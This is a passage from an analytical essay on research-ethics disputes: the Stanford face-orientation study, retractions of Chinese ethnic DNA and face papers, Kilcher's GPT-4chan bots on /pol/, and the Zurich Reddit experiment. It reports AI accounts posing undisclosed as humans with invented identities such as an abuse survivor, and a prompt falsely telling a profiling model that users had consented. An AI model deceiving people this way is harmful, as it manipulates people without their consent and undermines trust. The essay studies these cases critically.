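A hostile government can learn from a published success that the attempt is worth making, which weakens the authors' claim that their work was of no value to anyone wanting to invade people's privacy. Kosinski also went beyond warnings. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell recount in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that he first called the criticism "knee-jerk" and then claimed that similar programs would soon measure intelligence, political orientation and criminal inclinations.

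In response to the backlash, the journal's editor, Shinobu Kitayama, confirmed to The Outline that "an ethical review is underway right at this moment" (*That study on artificially intelligent "gaydar" is now under ethical review*). The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, had completed the review by 19 September, eleven days after the joint statement, and the paper passed. The journal published it in 2018. The authors put anonymised data and their code online, with permission from Stanford's ethics committee.

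The outcry led the journal to re-examine the study's ethics, even though the groups had addressed their statement to others. But an ethics check could not establish whether the program relied on facial features or on other aspects of the photographs, or whether someone might misuse it.

### What the program had picked up

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and found differences between gay and straight respondents in make-up, glasses and facial hair that could account for much of what the program detected. In the same kind of pair test for women, they guessed that the woman who wears eyeshadow is straight, and tossed a coin if both or neither do. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about things such as hair length and lipstick, raised the figure to 70%, close to the program's 71%. They also argued that straight men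 tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so a program could mistake the camera angle for face shape.

This is strong evidence that grooming could produce such a result, at least for women. It does not prove that the program used grooming, because the survey recorded people's answers, not how the program worked.

Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) tested the claim on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. Its neural network scored 68% for men, worse than the original, and 77% for women, slightly better. Leuner then blurred the pictures until little remained but brightness and broad areas of colour. A program trained on these still scored 63% for men and 72% for women, so much of the signal did not depend on fine facial detail. Leuner found no link between orientation and the angle of the head, and the programs' predictions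 stayed much the same when people changed their make-up, glasses or facial hair. These results count against some of the explanations offered by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Leuner left open how much of the signal came from facial structure and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

Dawei Wang (2022), in the journal that had published the original study, found that masking or blurring a photograph does not reliably hide the person's sexual orientation. He concluded that companies and governments, rather than individuals, should be responsible for protecting privacy.

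*Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics, last updated in March 2022, lists both studies as successful replications. They do replicate the finding that dating photographs carry information about orientation, which makes "junk science" look like an overstatement. But neither study shows that gay and straight people have differently built faces. Calling Bullshit, a website that teaches people to spot bad reasoning with data, uses Kosinski and Wang's original study as an exercise in judging which conclusions a set of results supports, and faults The Economist and the Guardian for "oddly credulous" coverage.

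An anonymous psychologist has since questioned the study's choice of photographs. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a message on a Columbia University statistics blog, the psychologist noted that the researchers had analysed only about half of the images they collected and alleged that the selection favoured a good result. Nobody has proved this, and the journal has not retracted the paper. Leuner's lower score for men could mean that the original figure was inflated, but different photographs could explain it equally well.

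### Moreau's campaign

Moreau's first campaign was against a government programme rather than a paper. In 2016 he learned that Kuwait had passed a law to collect DNA profiles from all its citizens and visitors. At his urging, the European Society of Human Genetics publicly opposed the law that September. After press coverage, the Kuwaiti parliament repealed it a year later. Moreau told Nature that he felt like a gambler who had bet everything on one number and won (*Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted*, 2024).

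That same year Moreau found out that officials in Xinjiang, in north-western China, were taking DNA from passport applicants. Xinjiang is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whom the Chinese authorities have detained in large numbers. Moreau searched the scientific literature and found dozens of papers on the DNA of Uyghurs and other minorities, as well as papers on identifying people's ethnicity from their faces. Journalists have reported that the Xinjiang authorities use cameras with software that picks out Uyghur faces. The Chinese government told Nature that the law protects the privacy of all its citizens, whatever their ethnic background.

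Over about five years, Moreau and a few others complained to publishers about 96 papers. About 60% had at least one author who worked for the police or other law enforcement. Moreau's unpublished review, reported in the South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*, found that 22% of Chinese forensic genetics papers involving the police or courts contained data on Uyghurs, who make up less than 1% of China's population. This may explain why he concentrated on minorities.

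He argued that people who live under such surveillance cannot freely refuse a researcher's request, least of all when a police officer is present, so their consent is worthless. He also thought that journals should not reward scientists for work that belongs to a system of oppression, regardless of any consent forms. Publishers acted on the consent argument in some cases, but did not cite the second argument as a reason for any retraction.

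### Four papers on recognising ethnicity by face

Nature traced what happened to four of the face papers that Moreau had challenged. IEEE, an engineering association, had published three of them, and Wiley the fourth.

| Paper | Outcome | Publisher's reason |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE, 2010: faces from three minority groups | Expression of concern | No consent policy at the time; consent now impossible to confirm |
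| IEEE, 2017: face database from Xinjiang | Expression of concern | The same |
| IEEE, 2019: study using a database of minority faces | Retraction | Data no longer accessible |
| Wiley, 2018: Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students | Expression of concern, amended in 2024 | Doubt about when the authors collected the photographs |

IEEE introduced its first policy on informed consent in September 2020 and refused to apply it to older papers. The formal reason for its only retraction was missing data, although IEEE added in the notice that it could not confirm whether a person pictured in the paper had consented.

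The Wiley paper was not retracted, despite a dispute over documents. Its five authors photographed 300 students aged 18 to 22, 100 from each of three ethnic groups, at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for minorities. The program they trained to tell the groups apart was 78% accurate using the part of the face that includes the eyes, nose and mouth, compared with 33% for random guessing. The paper was published online in August 2018 and drew wide criticism in May 2019, after a graduate student, Os Keyes, tweeted about it.

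Wiley defended the article that November. The publisher had consent forms and a letter of approval from the Chinese university, and it told Moreau and others that the article was "about a specific technology, and not an application of that technology". However, as Kirsty Needham of Reuters reported, the authors had written that face recognition had great potential in border control, customs checks and public security.

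Reporters at IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, obtained the documents for their article *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. The consent form was undated and unsigned, and did not state that the researchers would use the students' faces to identify ethnicity. The approval letter was dated two months after the authors submitted the paper.

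One author, Wanquan Liu, had worked at Curtin University in Australia. In August 2021 Curtin found that he had not obtained informed consent or the required ethics approval, and it asked Wiley to retract the paper. By then he had resigned and moved to a Chinese university, and he did not respond to requests for comment. Wiley kept the paper because Dalian Minzu University had approved the research. In January 2022 it removed Curtin's name from the paper and added a note, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), which cites that approval and says that Curtin did not endorse the research.

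Moreau then sent Wiley a 2012 master's thesis that seemed to use the same photographs, although the authors had given 2014 as the year of collection. Wiley had already published an expression of concern in 2020. It amended this in March 2024 with *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), which added that a 2010 conference paper also appeared to use the collection and that the authors had not clarified the dates. If they took the photographs years earlier than they said, their account of when the students consented is also wrong. The paper does not seem to have been retracted, more than seven years after Keyes's tweet.

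### How long the DNA papers took

Publishers went further with DNA research. In an early case in 2020, a journal retracted a study for lack of ethics committee approval (Retraction Watch, *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted as dozens of papers come under scrutiny for ethical violations*, 2020). In August and September 2021, Springer Nature retracted two papers over doubts about consent. The chief forensic scientist of China's Ministry of Public Security was an author of both (Center for Genetics and Society, *Two scientific journals retract articles involving Chinese DNA research*). One directly connected DNA research with face analysis, because its authors had looked for gene variants that affect face shape in 612 Uyghurs from Tumxuk, a city in Xinjiang (For Better Science, 2021). Such findings could help police estimate a suspect's appearance from DNA.

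In December 2021 Springer Nature's journal *Human Genetics* retracted a much larger study, with samples from nearly 38,000 men across China. The Intercept (2021) credited the retraction to a two-year campaign by Moreau. The retraction also led the curators of an international database that police forces can use to remove the men's profiles collected for the study. They left thousands of profiles that the study's authors had taken from earlier papers.

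The time from complaint to decision ranged from three months to almost three years. PLOS retracted a study of Tibetans in January 2023, three months after Moreau wrote to it. *BMC Public Health* took about four months to retract a study of Uyghurs in Tumxuk because the researchers had not obtained proper ethics approval before recruiting people. According to the Taipei Times (2024), Moreau raised his concerns with the editor-in-chief of Wiley's *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* in March 2021, and the journal issued the retractions in February 2024. In the meantime, eight or nine members of its editorial board (accounts differ) had resigned over its failure to act.

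By January 2024, publishers had retracted 12 of the 96 papers and closed seven cases without action. They were still investigating 74, of which 47 carried no warning to readers. Virginia Barbour, a former chair of COPE, criticised this lack of transparency and said journals should alert readers when an investigation takes two or three years.

The next month, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine. Three later notices appeared in *Frontiers in Genetics* in March 2024, *Scientific Reports* in June 2024 and *Forensic Sciences Research* in November 2025. They bring the total to at least 33. Nobody seems to have published a complete count since Nature's, so the number up to 2026 may be higher.

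Press attention probably helped bring about the retraction in the *Scientific Reports* case. Springer Nature had not followed up Moreau's 2022 complaint about police involvement until Nature's reporters contacted it. Five months after Nature's article appeared, the editors retracted the paper because a police officer may have been present when the researchers took samples (retraction note, 2024). Two authors disagreed, including Dennis McNevin, a forensic geneticist in Australia, who had told Nature that he had no evidence of coercion.

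### Whether the documents were in order

Publishers told Nature that they had retracted the first 12 papers because they could not establish informed consent. Publishers gave similar reasons for the later retractions. Wiley cited "inconsistencies between the consent documentation and the research reported" in its 2024 notice for a study of Tibetan DNA. The publisher of the *Frontiers* paper said in its 2024 notice that the ethics committee could not confirm having approved the study. The editors of *Forensic Sciences Research* said in their 2025 notice that they retracted their paper because, after about two years of inquiry, they still could not determine whether the research had needed approval.

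Most of these publishers retracted papers because the authors could not show that people had agreed or that a committee had approved the work. The publishers had not proved that anybody was forced to give blood. This is a lower standard than clear evidence of misconduct, and it puts the burden of proof on the authors, but authors with adequate documents can keep their papers. MDPI, the publisher of the journal *Genes*, closed the seven cases without action because the authors sent in their ethics paperwork and the review committees confirmed it. When Moreau appealed to COPE, COPE told Nature that it reviews only how a journal handles a complaint, not the editorial decision.

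Documents may show very little about consent in Xinjiang. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist who spent 15 months in detention there from August 2013, told Nature that he had signed forms saying he gave blood freely. "How don't we sign it?" he asked. "We are prisoners."

Moreau would therefore retract all Chinese studies in forensic population genetics, which he thinks may number more than 500. His reasoning is strongest for detainees and for samples that police officers collected. Retracting every study without examining each one would also remove papers whose participants agreed willingly. Researchers also want the police database to represent every population, since gaps can bias the analysis of DNA from a crime scene. Maria De Ungria, a population geneticist in the Philippines, would ask the communities whether they want their DNA in it. Martin Zieger, a forensic geneticist in Switzerland,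 thinks a retraction for lack of consent is a better reason to remove data.

The complaints changed the rules for later papers. Springer Nature told its editors at the end of 2019 to take extra care with studies of vulnerable groups, and MDPI adopted a similar policy in 2021. IEEE now requires authors to confirm that they had consent and a review committee's approval.

The Stanford study shows how much depends on institutional approval. Wang and Kosinski used photographs that people had posted to find a partner, not to let a program sort them by orientation. The people in Hashemi and Hall's mugshots had not volunteered for research either. But Wang and Kosinski's study passed the ethics check and stayed in print, while Hashemi and Hall never asked their committee and had their paper retracted. A publisher that judges papers by approval and consent can act when approval is missing or a consent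 form is unconvincing. It would have no grounds to retract a new study that sorted Uyghur faces if the participants had signed consent forms and a committee had approved it in advance, however useful the police might find it.

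## The 2022 statement condemning GPT-4chan

Publishers could retract the face and DNA papers because the researchers had needed journals to publish them. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built and tested GPT-4chan without a journal, university or ethics committee. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, was the only gatekeeper he dealt with, and it had blocked all downloads well before hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning him.

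### What Kilcher built and released

4chan is an anonymous message board. Its "politically incorrect" section, /pol/, is notorious for racism, antisemitism, misogyny and conspiracy theories. In 2020 Antonis Papasavva and four colleagues published a dataset for researchers containing 134.5 million /pol/ posts from about 3.3 million threads, covering three and a half years. Kilcher used the dataset to fine-tune GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters released by the open-source group EleutherAI. GPT-J continues whatever text a user gives it, and after the fine-tuning it did so in the style of /pol/. Andrey Kurenkov, a PhD student at Stanford, wrote in The Gradient (2022) that the project took about three months.

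Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without disclosing that it was a program. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reported that he started with one bot and later added nine more, and that the ten wrote about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods. On one of those days they wrote around 15,000, or one every six seconds, which Kilcher said was more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day.

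Users noticed somebody in the Seychelles who seemed to post in every thread. Some suspected a government agent or a team, and others suspected a bot. Users eventually identified the bots by their blank messages. People on /pol/ often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not attach a picture. Users kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher switched his bots off.

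He revealed this on 3 June 2022 in a video called "This is the worst AI ever". His Reddit post, also titled *This is the worst AI ever*, linked to the model, a website where anyone could try it, his code and the dataset. He released the code for running the model on a server, but not the code that made the bots post. He also offered to share records of the bots' conversations with researchers who contacted him. In the model's documentation, he warned that the model would very probably produce hate speech and strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits.

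### How Hugging Face came to block it

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. The company was working on a gating feature but had not finished it, and it did not ask him to wait. A staff member later wrote in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on the model's page, that the company should have asked him to wait.

On the day the video came out, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, alerted Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face on Twitter. On 6 June she set out her objections on Twitter and in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, had opened on the model's page. Oakden-Rayner saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan text and testing it. She objected that Kilcher had exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to hateful posts without their knowledge or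 consent, which she said no ethics board would have allowed. She also objected that anyone could download the model. Medical researchers often share sensitive data only with people who register, describe their project and sign an agreement, and she wanted Hugging Face to do the same for harmful models.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the experiment on 4chan was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but that after much internal debate the company had decided to keep the model because Kilcher had given clear warnings and the company had disabled the tool for trying it on the page. Delangue thought that researchers could learn from it. Other users pointed out that a visitor using the model on a web page posed much less risk than somebody who downloaded the files and generated posts in bulk. They argued that if gating was coming, Hugging Face should take the files down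 until it was ready.

The company's engineers rushed out a first version of gating on 7 June and applied it to GPT-4chan. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), published the same day, reports Delangue as saying that Hugging Face had since gone further and blocked all downloads. Mellor also reported the removal on 10 June. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times.

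Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case and no department to enforce one (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating model marketplaces*), so its staff improvised. One of them explained in *Conditions for availability* that they had weighed open and reproducible research, the spread of harmful racist and sexist content, and cooperation with the developer. They tried cooperation first, but felt they had to act quickly and ran out of time. They then decided that the harm outweighed the value of openness.

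The company later made the block indefinite because it could find no licence or form of gating that would ensure people used the model only for research. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, covered that decision the next day without mentioning any collective statement, which suggests that even the indefinite block preceded the statement.

The order of events is clearer than in the Harrisburg case, where Springer gave its dates only afterwards. Hugging Face debated the matter publicly at the time, and its staff said they had re-examined the model because people had spoken out about it. Ordinary criticism from a few named people therefore achieved within days what a censure might have demanded.

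### A statement with no demands

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a political scientist there, published *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan* on 21 June, at least eleven days after Hugging Face blocked the model. The statement had 360 signatories by 5 July.

The signatories wrote that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying large language models responsibly, but that its members still had to condemn clearly irresponsible practices. They accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect such speech. They condemned Kilcher's decision to deploy the bots, which had posted more than 30,000 messages without being labeled as bots. They noted that people had linked /pol/ to white supremacist violence such as the mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, the month before, and concluded that Kilcher's actions "deserve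 censure".

Some coverage blurred the distinction between training the model and deploying it. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reported that researchers condemned the model's creation, which the signatories had been careful not to do.

Liang and Reich's statement also made no demands of Kilcher, Hugging Face or anyone else, whereas the letter about the Harrisburg paper had made three demands of publishers. Kilcher had stopped the bots before he published the video, so there was no deployment left to end. A gatekeeper could still influence only the downloadable model, which the signatories hardly discussed.

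They seem to have wanted to establish a norm. The month before, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and its centre for research on foundation models had called for community norms on releasing such models, and GPT-4chan was an unusually clear case to start with. It did not matter much for this purpose that the bots had stopped, because a profession can decide after the event what it will not accept, and people planning something similar may take notice.

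The statement was vague as a norm, though. The signatories wrote that the deployment did not meet "any test of reasonableness", but did not say what such a test would be. A developer who wanted to run a similar experiment properly could not learn from the statement whether to label the bots, ask for consent, seek an outside ethics review or give up the idea. Oakden-Rayner's comments from two weeks earlier were more useful for that.

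In *Automated Trolling* (2022), Annette Vee of the University of Pittsburgh doubted that there was an "AI community" to hold such norms. She described the statement as a couple of hundred credentialed researchers writing to thousands, perhaps millions, of enthusiasts who could get models, data and courses free online. Most of the signatories belonged to universities and companies, which can at least in principle discipline their staff, but Kilcher had worked outside any such institution, and others could do the same.

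The prominent signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Mila institute in Montreal; Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's AI research laboratory; Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere; and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, a co-author of its report on the staged release of GPT-2. Dozens of PhD students also signed, as did engineers from Google, Microsoft and Apple. Papasavva and one of his co-authors, Savvas Zannettou, signed too, though Kilcher had trained the model on their dataset. So did Kurenkov, who had written in The Gradient that Kilcher's actions were harmful and unethical only "to some extent".

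### Whether the bots or the model did harm

Kilcher defended himself by asking his critics for a single concrete instance of harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that nobody could have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He told Vice that he had heard only "vague grandstanding statements". He also said that he was a YouTuber rather than an academic, and that the whole thing was a prank.

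The request combines the claim that nobody had shown any harm with the claim that his model let people do nothing new. It also covers both the bots and the download, which raise different problems.

The posts themselves probably did little damage on /pol/. People went there expecting abuse, and Kilcher said his bots were milder than the usual users. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind who later signed the statement, thought the bots had reinforced the board's views and might have pushed somebody over the edge. That is possible but hard to confirm on an anonymous board. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 259* lists users of social platforms as the people allegedly harmed, but the entry relies on two press articles from June 2022, so it is not independent evidence of harm.

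But no one disputes the deception. For two days, people argued with a program they took for a person, and none had agreed to take part. Researchers normally need consent even for experiments that turn out to be harmless, so the lack of documented harm does not answer this complaint. The same complaint came up in 2025, when researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit. Kurenkov read the public messages on Kilcher's Discord server and found that Kilcher had at first meant to write a paper about the bots, as a kind of Turing test of whether people could tell them from humans. This weakens a possible defense that the project was a prank and research ethics did not apply.

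Kilcher was citing the lack of documented harm within days of the release, so it is weak evidence that making the model available for download was safe. The Gradient compares this to publishing a kit for making malware and declaring it safe because nobody has yet reported an attack. Os Keyes, whose tweet had drawn attention to the Dalian face paper in 2019, told Vice that the harm was obviously foreseeable and that asking for proof of it missed the point.

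The argument from existing models is stronger. GPT-J and the dataset were both public, so anyone with the skill and some computing power could have made the same model. Kilcher had also withheld the posting code, and most websites require users to log in, which makes automatic posting harder than on 4chan. He also said that the model was hard to steer towards a chosen target and behaved oddly.

Still, the model produced abuse more readily than GPT-J. KCramer prompted it four times, each time with a harmless tweet from her own feed, and got offensive text three times. One reply was a single racial slur. Another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Four trials are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the model could produce hate speech without being asked for it.

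Kilcher had saved other people the work of fine-tuning, explained roughly how to do it and provided code for running the model. He admitted that the effect of releasing more information "is never exactly zero", but doubted that it was significant here. He may have been right about skilled programmers, but the release removed the hardest step for people who could write a simple bot and had never trained a model.

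His argument also weakens the case for releasing the model. Kilcher said researchers needed it to reproduce his results. But if making another copy was so easy that the release didn't help people who wanted to abuse the model, it didn't help researchers much either. He could have sent the model to those who asked, as he had offered to do with the records of the bots' conversations.

### The score on TruthfulQA

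Kilcher's other defence was a scientific result. GPT-4chan had scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on a test called TruthfulQA, and in the video he announced that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". Delangue gave this claim as one of his reasons for keeping the model online at first.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The researchers call such answers imitative falsehoods because a model trained to predict human text learns to repeat false claims that people often write. Larger models predict human text better, and they generally did worse on this test.

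The test has two forms. In one, the model chooses between prepared answers. The researchers calculate how likely the model is to produce each answer and take the share that falls on the true ones:

score = likelihood of the true answers / likelihood of all the answers, true and false

On a question with one true and one false answer, guessing scores 50% on average. A model that has learned the misconception behind the false answer might give the true one a probability of only 30%. If further training leads the model to give both answers equal probability, its score rises to 50%, although it has learned nothing about the question.

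This is probably much of what happened to GPT-4chan. Lin and colleagues had found that no model did significantly better than guessing on this form of the test and that most did worse. The six-billion-parameter GPT-J, which Kilcher fine-tuned to make GPT-4chan, was 12% less truthful than a much smaller relative. Kurenkov noted that GPT-4chan still scored below chance, but by less than GPT-J and GPT-3. He suggested that the fine-tuning had made it forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, and he predicted that training GPT-J on random strings of characters would raise the score even more. He did not run that experiment, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

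In the other form of the test, the model writes its own answer. GPT-4chan did better here too, but an answer counts as truthful if it contains no false statement. "No comment" counts, as does a true remark about something else, and an unrelated insult might too. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured whether answers were informative. With the best prompt they tried, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The person they tested was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

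Instead of paying people to mark every answer, researchers can use another language model trained on human judgements of earlier models' answers. Few of those answers would have looked like posts on /pol/, so that model's marks for GPT-4chan's answers may be unreliable.

*Yotsuba*, a more recent reworking of GPT-4chan by frzr-labs, uses a cleaned version of the same dataset and a newer base model, Qwen 2.5, with seven billion parameters. Its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 56.3 to 48.5 after training on /pol/. Its developers concluded that conspiracy theories and satire had made it worse at picking out facts. The drop suggests that 4chan text does not make models more truthful in general.

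Kilcher later said that the result had exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks, and Vee accepted this as a legitimate contribution to research. The point is fair, since a test that ranks GPT-4chan as the most truthful model clearly needs careful interpretation. But Kilcher could have made it by publishing the scores, without putting 30,000 posts on a public forum or offering the model for open download. Calling the model "more truthful" was also a poor way to describe a flaw in the test.

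### One researcher and 360 signatories

Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but also objected to the statement. He said a condemnation letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. He thought there must be more civil and practical ways to respond.

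The signatories, who included senior people at the largest AI companies, named one man and no company. Vee asked whether others shared the responsibility: the people who wrote the posts on /pol/, the researchers who collected them, OpenAI for developing powerful language models, and Hugging Face for hosting them. Companies had made bad mistakes with their own bots. AI Business recalled that in 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and 4chan users quickly taught it to write offensive messages.

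For most of the signatories, condemning Kilcher, a YouTuber, was also safer than condemning an employer. Google had parted with Timnit Gebru and then Margaret Mitchell after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Vee says both were fired, although Google said that Gebru had resigned.

But Microsoft, unlike Kilcher, had not set out to build an abusive bot, and Tay's users knew that they were talking to a program. Kilcher chose the most toxic text he could find, hid what his bots were and advertised the result as the worst AI ever. Professionals with no agreed rules have good reason to begin with a case that almost none of them would defend. Kilcher was not powerless either, since he was the chief technology officer of a company called DeepJudge and 143,000 people had watched the video by mid-June. The signatories did not ask anyone to punish him.

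Tran's objection is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the statement's form than of its content. Liang and Reich could have proposed a rule, such as a ban on running unlabelled bots on public forums, and cited GPT-4chan as an example. Such a rule would have given other developers guidance and also applied to the signatories' employers.

After her exchange with Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. She shared a summary of them on 9 June, describing the abuse as a consequence of speaking out against unethical behaviour in AI. She had spoken under her own name, two weeks before anybody could sign a joint statement. Hundreds of signatures make it harder to single out one critic for abuse, which is a reason to protest collectively even when the gatekeeper has already acted. However, a statement with that many signatures can also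 encourage a crowd to turn on the person it names.

### Copies, successors and Hugging Face's rules

The block stopped further downloads from Hugging Face, but one user had already put the model on the Internet Archive, and others shared it by torrent. Kilcher asked whether he could link to another source from the model's page. A staff member thought probably not, because that would defeat the purpose of the block. A company called Cynthia Systems later wrote in the same discussion that it was making backup copies of controversial models and might use GPT-4chan to build a hate speech detector.

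Kilcher continued to work in the field after the censure. His Hugging Face profile lists him as a member of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chat assistant, and links to a paper from April 2023. He uploaded another model in August 2022, two months after the statement. Some people may have declined to work with him because of GPT-4chan, but his profile suggests that other open-source developers still welcomed him.

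Other developers have since trained models on 4chan posts. v2ray released two on Hugging Face, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on posts mostly from 2023 and none from /pol/. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray wrote that there had been no serious attempts for a long time after the original. The controversy may have put people off, or few people may have wanted such a model.

Yotsuba's developers did use /pol/, but they adopted much of what Kilcher's critics had asked for. They give the files only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose identity they can check, and they review each request individually. Their licence forbids showing the model's output to anyone who has not agreed to see it, which would rule out Kilcher's experiment. They also run a website where people can try the model, so access to its output is less restricted than access to the files.

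Hugging Face does not ban every model trained on /pol/, since it now hosts Yotsuba, a gated successor to GPT-4chan. In 2022 the company rejected gating for GPT-4chan because no mechanism could guarantee proper use. Yotsuba's developers decide who gets access, but they cannot see what approved users do with the files.

Gorwa and Veale found that by 2023 Hugging Face and similar platforms were relying on licences, restricted access, automatic moderation and openly developed policies. The platforms were regulating themselves, with little guidance from the law. Gorwa and Veale argue that moderating a model is harder than moderating a post because a model can contain harmful content and also be used to produce far more of it, and many models have both good and bad uses. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion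 and had promised to leave the platform open.

### Using 4chan text to make a model less toxic

Three years after the controversy, a Harvard team used the same dataset in a way that fits the exception the signatories had allowed. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's toxic output is easier to reduce afterwards if the model has been trained on more hate speech.

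Developers usually filter toxic text out of a model's training data. Li's team suspected that this leaves the model with a muddled idea of toxicity. A language model represents concepts as directions in a space of numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. The team measured the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |v_i · v_j|, for all *j* other than *i*

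Here v_i and v_j are the directions of the two concepts, each of length 1. A value near 0 means the concept overlaps little with any other, and a value near 1 means it nearly coincides with another. If toxicity overlaps with some harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also damages the harmless concept. In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the team added more examples of it.

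They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, from scratch. They used the same amount of clean web text for each version and added 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point better on average in the version with the most 4chan data.

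To reduce toxicity, the team used steering, in which a program shifts some of the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxic text while the model writes. They also tried instructing the model to be respectful. The table gives toxicity scores on a standard set of prompts, from 0 to 100 (lower is better).

| Method | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
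| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the clean model and lost little of its ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity but noticeably damaged that ability, more than it did in the clean model. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and the benefit shrank at higher proportions.

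The team also attacked the models with prompts designed to make them produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 4chan data and 46% of the time against the model trained without it. Without steering, they succeeded about 80% of the time against both, so adding 4chan data did not by itself make the model more resistant.

Li and colleagues used small models, and a much larger one might behave differently. They measured toxicity automatically, and they warn that developers would have to find the right proportion of 4chan text for themselves. Their results do not vindicate Kilcher, since they posted nothing on anybody's forum and mixed the 4chan text with much more clean data. Hugging Face's block on GPT-4chan did not hinder them, because they needed only the dataset, which had stayed public.

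## The 2025 experiment with undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

The researchers who ran undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025 had approval from an ethics committee at the University of Zurich, unlike Kilcher, who ran his bots on 4chan without asking one. Even so, three days after the forum's moderators made the experiment public, the university announced that the researchers would not publish the results.

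### The accounts and their invented lives

The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members. Users post opinions, ask others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI text.

The researchers have kept their names secret, but they set out their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each suitable new post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

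- For a generic reply, language models saw only the post.
- For a personalised reply, the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- For a "community aligned" reply, the researchers used a model fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas.

The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts then posted the winner after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours. The researchers said one of them had checked every comment for harmful content.

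According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it did not need to consider ethics or privacy.

Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else. The remaining 13 kept going at 10 to 15 posts a day, according to the researchers. The moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments.

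Some accounts supported their arguments with invented experiences. In *META*, the moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment, a supposed survivor of statutory rape said a 22-year-old woman had targeted him when he was 15. The researchers did not mention these identities in their draft.

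### How persuasive the comments were

The researchers compared how often their comments won a delta with the rate for comments that people had written directly under a post.

| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

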